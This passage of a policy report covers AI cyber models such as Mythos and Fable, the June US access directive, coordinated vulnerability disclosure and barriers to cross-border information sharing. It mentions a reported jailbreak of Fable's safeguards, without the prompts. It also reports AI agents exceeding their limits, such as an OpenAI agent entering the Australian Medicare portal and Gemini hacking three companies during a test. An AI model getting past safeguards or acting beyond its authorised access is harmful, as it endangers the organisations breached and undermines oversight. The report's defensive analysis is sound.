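In the spring, however, the US government was reportedly fighting Anthropic's plan to give access to another 70 organisations, according to Just Security, which gives no reason for the objection. The government evidently dropped its objection, since Anthropic gave access to about 150 organisations on 2 June after several weeks of work with the government and others.

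Critics also worry about who makes these choices. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restrictions give a few companies and US agencies power over everyone else, and that a government can use them to punish a company it dislikes. It also argues that restrictions draw money and attention away from patching. Just Security calls Glasswing a promising start but criticises it for leaving too much to the judgement of individual companies.

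A wide release would have given attackers the model too. By late May, maintainers had patched only 6% of the flaws reported to them. Attackers could have searched the same code and found many of the other 94%. More defenders would also have had the model, but for open-source software their reports would have added to a backlog that maintainers were already struggling to clear.

This reply justifies a delay better than it justifies the way Anthropic chose its partners. The company could have kept the model from the public and still let an independent body decide which hospitals or countries to admit. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and objects mainly to making such restrictions permanent.

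### The June directive as a test

On 12 June, the Trump administration issued a directive that suddenly restricted access to Anthropic's latest AI models. It said it feared that hostile actors could get around the models' safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Bove also cites a report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

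There is a reasonable case for acting quickly on such a warning. Fable had been on sale for three days, a large technology company had reported a way past its safeguards, and officials did not trust the developer to deal with it. They could undo an order within weeks, as they did, but not a successful attack on a power grid.

However, the order seems to have denied attackers very little. Anthropic later gave the task from Amazon's report to other models, and all of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, also described them as prompts for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

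The order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use and which deliberately had fewer safeguards than Fable. A report that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards was therefore a weak reason to end those partners' access to Mythos 5. Suspected Chinese access might have been a stronger reason, but the administration never published evidence of it.

Defenders lost both models for at least two weeks. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies were the first to get Mythos 5 back. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need in a shared crisis.

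Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), which asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. SC Media counted more than 100 signatories. By 16 June there were nearly 150, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

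The signatories argued that Amazon's researchers had asked Fable whether a piece of code was insecure, and that any model must be able to judge this to write secure code. Not all of them wanted AI regulation, but if the government was going to regulate models, they wanted it to rely on scientific evaluations, make rules democratically, give companies time to fix problems and restrict no more than necessary.

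They wrote that taking Mythos-class models away from defenders was dangerous, but also that these models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which weakens their case. If other models are just as good, defenders could have switched to them and lost little. The argument is stronger if it is limited to Amazon's findings. Other models could reproduce those findings, so restricting access to the new models did not hinder attackers much, while defenders lost whatever the new models did better.

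Lutnick publicly explained the decision to lift the controls by saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", ensure agreement across the government and strengthen American leadership in AI. He did not say what had made the model safe enough. The visible changes were the new classifier and Anthropic's promises of closer cooperation. In *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, CyberScoop expected the classifier to make Fable even harder to use for defence, and quoted Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush and called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

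The government could probably have got the same improvements with less harm. An executive order of 2 June had already set up voluntary testing of new models for up to 30 days before release, and Anthropic had let US officials test Fable's safeguards before launch. With a published standard for judging a jailbreak, officials could have asked for a better classifier while letting defenders keep using Mythos 5.

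### Other ways to help defenders

Some alternatives grant access based on the user's role. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber give vetted defenders more capable tools. A Canadian engineer who protects a hospital could qualify and an American with no security role would not, whereas the June directive excluded the Canadian and allowed the American. In a May letter published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), members of the US House asked Cairncross to expand this kind of controlled access and to plan for large numbers of disclosures.

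Checking someone's job does not reveal what they will do with the model, and a thief can use a verified account. Vetting also favours organisations that already have security staff. A village clinic without them would gain little from being allowed to apply.

A public version with strong safeguards can reach the clinic, or at least the small company that looks after its computers, but the classifiers also block some legitimate users' requests. Anthropic and several Glasswing partners have proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on at least the first measure. The scores would be more credible if someone other than the developers assigned them.

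Developers can also run the model themselves and share only the results. On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that lets maintainers of eligible open-source projects request a scan. The projects get findings from a powerful model without access to the model itself, and an attacker can't use the service to search a bank's network. However, no human reviews the reports before the maintainers receive them. Anthropic started the service partly because it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, so maintainers now have to do the remaining checking. Stenberg's experience suggests this could be a lot of work.

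None of these measures gives maintainers more time. Anthropic's $4 million for open-source security groups comes to less than $800 for each flaw it had disclosed by November, although it has also offered free use of its models and help with sorting reports. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, has proposed a billion-dollar public-interest fund, according to Security Boulevard (2026). A tenth of that fund, spent on repairs, would be 25 times Anthropic's donation. The Trump administration, however, has proposed cutting CISA's 2027 budget by $700 million.

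## What information would countries share, and how?

Extra staff and money speed up repairs only after someone tells the right people what to repair. International statements usually call this "information sharing", a phrase vague enough that two governments can agree to it while wanting different things. One may want details of unpatched flaws, while the other may want notice before the next model goes on sale.

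### Six kinds of information

Kinds of information differ in how long they stay useful and how much damage a leak would do, so a country may be right to share one kind freely and guard another. The times in the table are rough.

| Information | Who holds it | Who needs it | How fast it goes stale | Harm if it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | The finder, then the software's maintainers | Maintainers first, then everyone who runs the software | Useful until users have installed the patch, which can take years | Attackers can use the flaw before a patch exists |
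| Threat intelligence on AI-enabled attacks | Victims, security companies, AI developers, intelligence agencies | The next likely victims | Network addresses in hours or days, methods in months | Attackers learn which traces gave them away |
| Results of model tests | Developers and government testers | Governments deciding how urgently to prepare | Weeks or months, until the next version | Little from a score, more from a full record of a successful attack |
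| Notice of a coming release | The developer, sometimes its government | Cyber agencies and operators of critical systems | Worthless on the day of release | Commercial damage, and a target for thieves |
| AI incidents and near misses | Often only the developer | The organisation affected, and other developers | Evidence in weeks or months, lessons in years | Embarrassment, lawsuits, and a pointer to a weak system |
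| Failures of safeguards | Whoever found the jailbreak, and the developer | The developer, and others with similar safeguards | Days or weeks, if the developer can fix it quickly | Anyone who can use the model can copy the technique at once |

Threat intelligence about AI-enabled attacks tends to be split among several organisations. A bank under attack sees the traffic reaching its servers. If the attackers are using a commercial model, the model's developer can see their requests, and perhaps the same account preparing to attack three other banks. Government agencies can combine this information into a general warning. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recently issued one about attackers who use AI agents against federal agencies and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*. A bank can tighten its defences in response to a general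 warning, but to block a particular group it needs the network address that group is currently using.

Test results go out of date because developers keep changing their models. If a foreign agency had based its plans on AISI's April results for Mythos Preview, those plans would have been outdated by May, when a newer version succeeded twice as often.

Giving notice of a release is a relatively small burden for a developer, which would not have to hand over the model. A date and a short description of the new capabilities would let a foreign cyber agency put more staff on duty for the first week.

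Many organisations delete old network logs to save storage, so evidence of an AI incident can be lost before the victim knows to look for it. OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal in June, and the company reported it 83 days later. An agency that kept its logs for 60 days would have deleted the relevant ones before the report arrived.

Safeguard failures are the most awkward to share, because a full description often includes the attack itself. Anthropic needed the prompts from Amazon's report to train a new classifier, but a ministry in another country needed to know only that Fable's safeguards had failed, what the model would do as a result, and when to expect a fix.

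### The machinery that already exists

Cybersecurity specialists have exchanged warnings across borders for decades. Their methods work well for sharing vulnerabilities and threat intelligence, but much less well for the other kinds of information in the table.

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw sets a date for publishing it, so that the software's maintainers have time to write a patch but can't delay indefinitely. Anthropic has been giving maintainers 90 days. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it aims to publish after 30 days if they are critical or high in severity and after 45 days if they are not, or when a patch is released if that is sooner. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days, according to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

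People in different countries also need to know that they are discussing the same flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known flaw its own number, such as CVE-2026-5194 for the wolfSSL flaw that let attackers forge security certificates. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the programme with US government money and authorises software makers and other organisations to assign numbers.

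Not every software flaw gets a CVE number, and one flaw in FreeRDP, a remote desktop program, has two. Anthropic counted 230 CVE records for its models' findings by 2 November, along with 503 advisories in a separate system run by the code-hosting site GitHub. Some maintainers release a fix without any advisory, and a hospital that looks only for CVE numbers will miss it.

Most governments have a computer emergency response team (CERT), which handles cyber incidents for a country or sector and exchanges warnings with its counterparts. Hundreds of these teams, including those of large companies, belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). Membership doesn't oblige a team to share anything, but it gives staff contacts they can call at night, including some they have met.

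Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) do similar work, each for a single industry. Hospitals, insurers and drug companies might pay fees to a health ISAC and send it reports of attacks. Its analysts remove the names and warn the other members. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says ISACs have succeeded in finance, energy and healthcare because they combine rules, reporting systems, daily coordination and contact with government in one lasting body.

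Senders use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to mark who may see a message. CISA (2023) traces the practice back nearly two decades, although FIRST did not publish a formal version until 2016. According to HKCERT, Hong Kong's response team, the 2022 version has four labels and adds a stricter form of one of them.

| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
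| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* lets senders translate a message but requires the label to stay untranslated, so a warning in Portuguese still carries the words TLP:AMBER. CIRCL, Luxembourg's response team, adds its own tag for cases where recipients must not reveal the source, such as a researcher who wants to stay anonymous, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) version 2*. None of these labels has legal force by itself, but a recipient who ignores one loses the sender's trust and may not receive the next warning.

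A list of ten thousand suspicious network addresses is hard to share by e-mail, so security teams use STIX, a standard machine-readable format for describing threats. A STIX record might contain the fingerprint of a malicious file, the dates for which that fingerprint is a useful warning sign, the name of a criminal group and a Traffic Light label. Organisations' servers exchange these records using a protocol called TAXII. A hospital's security software can fetch a record from its ISAC and start blocking the file within minutes, without anyone there reading a report.

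### One flaw in thirty countries

In a hypothetical case set in February 2027, a restricted model in one country finds a flaw in a library (code that other programs include) that hospitals in 30 other countries use to open medical scans. An attacker could send a hospital a manipulated scan and take control of the computer that opened it. The model's developer follows Anthropic's new disclosure policy. Anthropic's published findings include a real high-severity flaw in DHIS2, an open-source system that many health ministries use to collect data.

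A flaw reported by an AI model is unconfirmed until someone reproduces it and rules out a false alarm. The number of AI findings already makes this difficult. By 2 November, outside security firms had reviewed only about 17% of the candidate flaws found by Anthropic's models.

Anthropic reviews the most serious findings first, so the flaw in the scan library would probably not be among the last it reviewed. The developer could also skip the review and report the flaw directly to the maintainers, as Anthropic had done with more than 60% of the flaws it had reported. The maintainers would then have to check the finding themselves, in addition to working through a growing backlog of repairs.

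The library's maintainers are two volunteers in a third country. A good report includes the affected version, steps to reproduce the flaw, its severity and a proposed patch. If the maintainers don't answer within 15 days, the developer aims to bring in an outside coordinator. By November, maintainers had responded to 3,635 of Anthropic's reports, or 71%. Some of the unanswered reports were recent, but missing replies are common enough to plan for. In this case, the volunteers reply on day 10.

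Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret until a patch is ready, a period called the embargo. The volunteers have 30 days from the first notice, and can ask for 14 more if they are making progress. The embargo protects hospitals only until an attacker finds the same flaw, which becomes more likely as capable models spread. If an attacker had a 10% chance of finding it each month, the risk of discovery would be 10% during a 30-day embargo and 27% during a 90-day embargo.

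This favours Anthropic's shorter deadline, but it gives the volunteers a third of the time to write the patch. If they miss the deadline, the developer aims to publish the flaw anyway, though it can make exceptions. Attackers everywhere then learn of a flaw that nobody has repaired. Unless maintainers patch much faster than they did in 2026, short deadlines could often expose unrepaired flaws.

On day 21 the developer has to decide whether to warn the 30 national CERTs. With a week's notice, a CERT could find out which hospitals use the library and ask them to have staff ready. It would need the library's name and the planned date, but not the details of the flaw.

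Every organisation that receives the news could leak it. If each has a 0.1% chance of doing so, telling 30 CERTs creates a leak risk of about 3%. If each CERT also tells 20 hospitals, 630 organisations know, and the risk rises to about 47%. The developer would mark the message TLP:AMBER+STRICT to keep it inside the CERTs, or TLP:AMBER to let them tell the hospitals they serve.

AI makes even this vague warning more dangerous. Even small open models recognised one of Mythos's discoveries when researchers showed them where to look. An attacker who heard only that the scan library had a serious flaw could have a model search just that library.

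The developer has no obligation to warn all 30 CERTs at the same time, or to warn them at all. In certain circumstances, OpenAI allows itself to disclose a vulnerability, without the maker's consent, to organisations that receive, analyse or pass on such information. Quartz (2026) reported that Project Glasswing's partners share their findings with outsiders at their own discretion, so a partner could warn the German CERT but not the Peruvian one.

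The volunteers release their patch on day 28. Hospitals are no safer yet, because they run imaging programs and scanners that contain the library, and each manufacturer has to put the new version into its product, test it and send out an update. Some manufacturers may not know that they use the library unless they keep a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. Attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw, and with a model like Mythos they may have a working exploit within hours, while the manufacturers may need weeks to send out their updates. The period between the patch and those updates is probably the most dangerous part of the process, and a quicker patch from the volunteers would not shorten it.

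The volunteers publish an advisory on the same day, with a CVE number, a severity rating and a list of affected versions. The advisory is now marked TLP:CLEAR, and CERTs translate it while health ISACs send it to their members. Anthropic's policy is generally to withhold the full technical details for another 30 days so that users can update first. This delay helps less once a model can work out the exploit from the patch, and it leaves defenders without details that might help them recognise an attack. Anthropic says it may publish sooner if that would materially help defenders.

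If attackers start using the flaw, CISA can add it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which helps organisations decide what to patch first. A congressional hearing in June also covered what CISA should do earlier in the process (transcribed in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, Hendrix, 2026). The chair, Andy Ogles, wanted to know how the agency would turn the government's early access to new models into practical guidance for people who run critical infrastructure.

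Finally, someone has to check that the hospitals have installed the update, but this is usually nobody's job. ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program* reports that when OpenAI extended its own security programme to repairs, it said, "Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone." Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, and notes that many users may not have installed it. A CERT can scan the internet for outdated web servers, but it can't see a workstation inside a radiology department, so it has to ask the hospital. If the 30 CERTs all asked how many hospitals use the library, how many have updated, and how many are still waiting for a manufacturer, they could see where help was most urgent.

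### What cyber practice lacks for AI

Governments have no common definition of an AI incident, whereas the CERTs in the example could agree on what a vulnerability was. One government might count only events in which an AI system caused harm, while another might count any case in which a system exceeded its authorised limits.

In the Medicare case, a rule based on harm would leave out the agent's earlier failed attempt to get data from a health institute. It might also leave out the break-in, because the portal held no individual medical records. A rule based on limits would probably include both. For the attacks with ARTEX on South Korean financial institutions, a rule based on harm would include them because they did real harm, while a rule based on limits would leave them out because the AI did what the criminals wanted. If a developer reported under one rule in Australia and the other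 in South Korea, nobody could meaningfully add up the two countries' totals.

Gekker and colleagues consider agreed categories for AI security incidents a prerequisite for nearly all other work on sharing information. The categories would separate the companies that provide an AI system from those that deploy it and those it is used against, because each has to respond differently. A provider might have to cut off a customer or go back to an earlier version of the model, while a hospital under attack needs help detecting the intruder and calling the police.

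The first report of an incident may also give the wrong cause. After November's outages, security experts suspected hurried patching, but on 2 December the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told a Senate hearing that an improperly configured router had caused the nationwide halt to flights. A reporting system has to allow corrections. Anthropic keeps mistaken entries in its public list of vulnerability findings and marks them as withdrawn or duplicate (*About this dashboard*, 2026). An incident register could do the same, so that countries that had acted on the first version would see the change.

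Test results are hard to share for a different reason. Two agencies can test the same model in good faith and reach different conclusions. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing an attack on each attempt. One agency reports a 30% success rate. Another allows ten attempts and counts the attack as possible if any of them works, which will happen 97% of the time.

The result also depends on the model's version, safeguards, tools and initial access, and on how much computing power it may use. AISI accidentally gave the models too much access in its hardest range, and anyone reading only the headline result would have missed this. A shared record therefore needs to include these conditions with the score.

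Even if countries ran identical tests, they would have to agree on which results should worry them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The policies often set thresholds using words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so a foreign government could not assume that two companies meant the same thing by those words. The scores measure companies' written policies in 2025, and the companies' actual practice may be better or worse.

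The US government is developing its own benchmarks for AI cyber capabilities through a classified process, under the executive order that Trump signed in June. The benchmarks may make results comparable between American agencies, but they won't help a foreign computer emergency response team that can't see them.

Reporting a model's behaviour is harder still. A software flaw belongs to a particular version and a patch removes it, whereas a jailbreak may work four times in ten, affect models from several companies, and stop working after an unannounced update. OpenAI has a policy for assigning CVE numbers, but asks people to report AI safety issues through separate channels. A company that sells a similar model has no equivalent of a CVE record to look up.

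One solution would be to split the report. The public part would name the affected models, describe the type of behaviour, and give the number of attempts and successes and the status of the fix. Only the developers and a few independent testers would receive the prompts. The finder could publish a hash of the full text, as Anthropic does for unpatched vulnerabilities, to prove later that nobody had altered it. A hash doesn't show that the jailbreak works, so a tester would still have to try the prompts. Choosing the public wording would also be difficult. "Unsafe cyber output" is too vague to help anyone prepare, but describing how the prompts disguised the request could let an attacker recreate them.

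### How experts rank information sharing

Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among projects for improving AI security, behind a US strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI. The experts ranked sharing sixth in cost-effectiveness.

The researchers, led by the AI security company Irregular and the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, interviewed five of the 30 experts they had invited and drew up a preliminary list of 60 projects. In a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added their own ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts rated how much work each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts on each one.

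They converted the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 points, to reflect the wording in their instructions, and then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The extra 1 stands for the new project. If three groups are already working on a problem, the formula gives a fourth group a quarter of the credit.

Information and incident sharing ranks highly on both lists partly because the researchers merged three projects after the scoring.

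| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Governments share intelligence on threats with AI developers | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| An organisation for sharing information, such as an ISAC for AI | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Recommended protocols for reporting AI incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

Intelligence sharing ranked second in importance, and reporting protocols ranked sixth in cost-effectiveness. The protocols moved up from seventh when the researchers removed a project that also appeared on the importance list. Neither these two nor an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI made the top ten on both lists. The protocols scored about seven times as high as the ISAC on cost-effectiveness, which suggests that governments should agree on a reporting form before they found an institution to receive the reports.

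The projects' exact ranks mean little because a single rater could change them. A 5 is worth 100 points and a 4 only 10, so if one of the 14 raters had given intelligence sharing a 4 instead of a 5, its average would have dropped by more than six points, moving it from second to fifth. The ranking is also weak evidence of what officials in Brazil or Japan would choose, because the researchers found participants largely through professional networks and the top project is specifically American.

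Irregular sells security testing, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from several of the recommendations. Independent reviewers with no financial interest checked the paper. This conflict of interest is more relevant to the high ranking of testing standards than to information sharing, which the paper does not list among the recommendations that match Irregular's services.

The researchers also give reasons that do not depend on the scores. A few competing developers hold most of the relevant knowledge and have few established ways to share it with each other or with the organisations that use their models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinates some of them, but there are gaps in its membership and in day-to-day sharing of security information.

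### A fusion centre for AI threats

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Rebecca Hersman (2026), a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, sets out a detailed plan for a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center where the government and AI developers could exchange classified information. She calls the June dispute over Fable and Mythos a "pickup game" in which the government and Anthropic made up the rules as they went, without an agreed set of facts.

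Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, new model capabilities and signs of foreign targeting, but not identifiable user logs or trade secrets. The government would tell them what real attackers were trying to do, so they could design safeguards. The centre would also run classified tests of frontier models, judge whether sensitive research data was safe to publish, and pass on warnings in a crisis.

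A company has little reason to report its own problems to a government that might punish it for them. Hersman therefore wants firewalls that stop officials from using the reports for punitive regulation or law enforcement. She also wants legal protection for companies that report in good faith. The centre would not collect foreign intelligence itself, and companies would help govern it. Her model is the US National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together analysts and information from several agencies under legal safeguards for Americans' data.

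Such a centre might have improved the June decision. Officials could have shown security-cleared Anthropic staff any evidence of Chinese access, and Anthropic could have demonstrated that other models reproduced the Amazon result. The two sides might still have disagreed, but the government could have weighed both sides' evidence before switching off the models for everyone.

The centre would initially do little for the hospitals in the example, because Hersman wants it to start with biological threats. She thinks unclassified sharing about cyber attacks is already better developed, and leaves AI cyber incidents and vulnerabilities to the ISACs. OpenAI's proposal is closer to what the hospitals need. TechInformed reported that the company has asked for a real-time hub where AI companies, cloud providers and others could share threat information and take urgent countermeasures. OpenAI also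 wants to connect to the channels governments already use, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*.

Before Mythos existed, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that a handful of companies held most of the technical expertise in advanced AI and that the US government was "playing catch-up" (CNAS, 2025). Both plans start from this problem. Governments abroad are further behind, and Hersman expects the gap to widen because those governments have limited access to the models.

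She would link the American centre to allied institutions instead of building a joint one, which she thinks would take too long to negotiate. She expects only a few staff, all American, to have security clearance. Everyone else would depend on "tear lines", less secret versions of reports that analysts write for others to read. American officials would decide what a Canadian or Japanese agency could see. That might still be enough for a CERT that can get its hospitals ready with only the name of a software library and a date.

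## What keeps governments and companies from sharing?

A computer emergency response team (CERT) can prepare the hospitals it serves for a software flaw only if someone tells it which library is affected, and those who know may prefer not to say. An intelligence agency might want to use the flaw, and a company might expect a lawsuit. Some governments would be willing to send a warning but can't find out what the developers know.

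### States that keep flaws for themselves

When a government agency finds a zero-day, it can tell the software's maker, which helps everyone who runs the software, or keep the flaw and spy with it. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which "equities" means the interests of different parts of the government. The White House published the rules in a November 2017 charter.

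The agency that found the flaw recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The NSA, which runs the secretariat, informs the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to object. These agencies include the CIA and the Defense Department, but also the Departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Homeland Security. If they disagree, they have seven business days to settle the matter or pass it to a review board, which can decide by majority vote. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and how useful it is for intelligence. The government aims to tell the product's maker within seven business days of deciding to disclose. Once a year, it reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

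Whether to share a flaw depends a lot on how likely someone else is to find it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, in *Taking Stock* (2017), used public bug reports and estimated 15 to 20% a year. Over five years, the chance that someone else finds a particular flaw is 25% at the first rate and 56% at 15% a year. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used the Windows exploit behind NotPetya for more than five years before it warned Microsoft.

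Both estimates predate models like Mythos. If several states and criminal groups run similar models over the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret.

Critics of the VEP point out that it exempts flaws covered by agreements with contractors or foreign partners, so an agency can buy an exploit on terms that forbid disclosure. The process is also set by a policy that a president can change. The government has said that it disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, but not how many it kept. That figure also suggests that the review board works slowly and could hardly keep up with an agency that used Mythos to find a thousand flaws in a month. Reformers have proposed putting the process into law. A law could also require agencies to disclose flaws in widely used software unless the board votes otherwise, and to publish the number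 they keep.

Under Chinese rules in force since 1 September 2021, a maker that learns of a security flaw in its product has two days to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a patch exists, and may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai who found a flaw in a German hospital system could therefore tell the manufacturer but not Germany's CERT.

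In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool built into a huge number of programs, and reported it to the tool's volunteer maintainers, following the practice of coordinated disclosure. According to Chinese press reports, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

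The main criticism of China's reporting rules is that the country's hackers may see reports of software flaws before anyone has a patch. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced how MIIT passes these reports to other bodies, including one with ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In 2022, Microsoft suggested that the rules probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of zero-days. That is plausible but hard to prove, because outsiders rarely learn how a hacker found out about a flaw.

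The Chinese rules also require makers to fix flaws quickly, and China isn't alone in requiring early reporting. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives makers 24 hours to notify the authorities, but only about flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so those attackers would learn little from the reports. Both the US and China could answer part of the criticism by more firmly separating the officials who receive reports of flaws from those who hack, though foreign governments would still have to trust that the separation was real.

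### Reports that belong to someone else

Intelligence services are also willing to share some threat intelligence with a few partners. They usually share it under originator control, which means the service that produced a report decides who else may see it.

Suppose the NSA tells its British counterpart, GCHQ, that a criminal group is using a particular server to attack hospitals. GCHQ can't pass this on to Brazil's CERT, or even to a British hospital, until the NSA agrees. If the report also draws on Australian information, Australia has to agree too. At two days each, the two requests would take four days, and by then the group may have moved to another server.

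Services accept these delays because a careless recipient could expose a source. They also take breaches seriously. In 2010 a British court published seven paragraphs summarising what American intelligence had told Britain about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee, although Washington had warned that publication could harm intelligence sharing. In 2013 Parliament limited the courts' power to order such disclosures.

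The usual remedy is to share a warning without revealing how the agency learned of the threat. The US government does this through its Automated Indicator Sharing programme, which sends signs of an attack directly to participants' security systems. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that a sign can be unclassified even if it came from a classified operation. This works well for a server's address, which many people could have noticed. But a warning that a particular government plans to use a particular AI model against ports may itself reveal that someone is monitoring that government's communications.

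### What companies stand to lose

A company that reports an attack admits that someone breached its systems, so its customers may sue and its regulator may open a case. An AI developer may also have to reveal how it trains and tests its models, which competitors would like to know.

The US Congress tried to reduce these fears with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act lets companies share signs of an attack, and ways to stop it, with each other and with the federal government. Sharing is voluntary, and companies must first remove personal information. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the Act's main protections.

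| What a company may fear | What the Act does |
|---|---|
| Someone sues over the sharing | Shields companies that follow its rules |
| Competitors who share look like a cartel | Says that this sharing does not break antitrust law |
| A regulator uses the report against the company | Limits the use of shared information in regulation and enforcement |
| A journalist or competitor requests the report | Exempts it from freedom of information laws |
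| The company gives up legal privilege or trade secrets | Preserves both when it shares with the government |

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits only over the sharing itself, so patients could still sue a hospital for losing their records. The Act also protects companies when they monitor their own networks, but not when they operate defensive measures there, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025). Its definitions exclude foreign powers, so an American developer that warned the German government directly could not count on the Act's protection.

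The Act also does not mention AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, thinks its definitions already cover much of what AI requires. He told Roll Call that he would still like Congress to add things such as distillation attacks.

Congress has had trouble keeping the Act in force. It was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and its protections have since lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Congress revived it each time with a short extension in a government funding law. In September 2026, before the Act could lapse again, a temporary funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December.

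By early December Congress had not renewed the Act. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House had passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but that the Senate had not begun debating its own version. Congressional negotiators were also discussing another temporary funding bill, which would run into late March. Earlier temporary bills had extended the Act, so another short extension was possible.

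Members of both parties support the long-term renewal. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, has blocked it because he wants the bill to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He will lose the chair in January because the Democrats won the Senate in November. Gary Peters, the leading Democratic advocate of renewal on the committee, is retiring.

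It is unclear how much the lapses have hurt sharing. Daniel had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. This may mean that companies with established partners already trust each other enough to keep sharing, or that legal protection was never the main problem. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, gives liability as one reason companies underused the Act, along with the flood of low-value information and how little government agencies shared in return.

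### Who has to report an AI incident?

The 2015 Act makes sharing information safer but does not require it, and AI developers have been slow to disclose incidents. OpenAI waited about a month after finding the Medicare breach to tell Australia. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Fischer and Presta (2026) use both cases in *AI Goes Off Script* to argue that the law has a gap.

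No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report such an incident. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours. But all three states define these incidents narrowly, and Fischer and Presta think no breakout so far has clearly qualified. The main federal law against hacking doesn't fill the gap, because prosecutors must prove that someone intended the unauthorised access.

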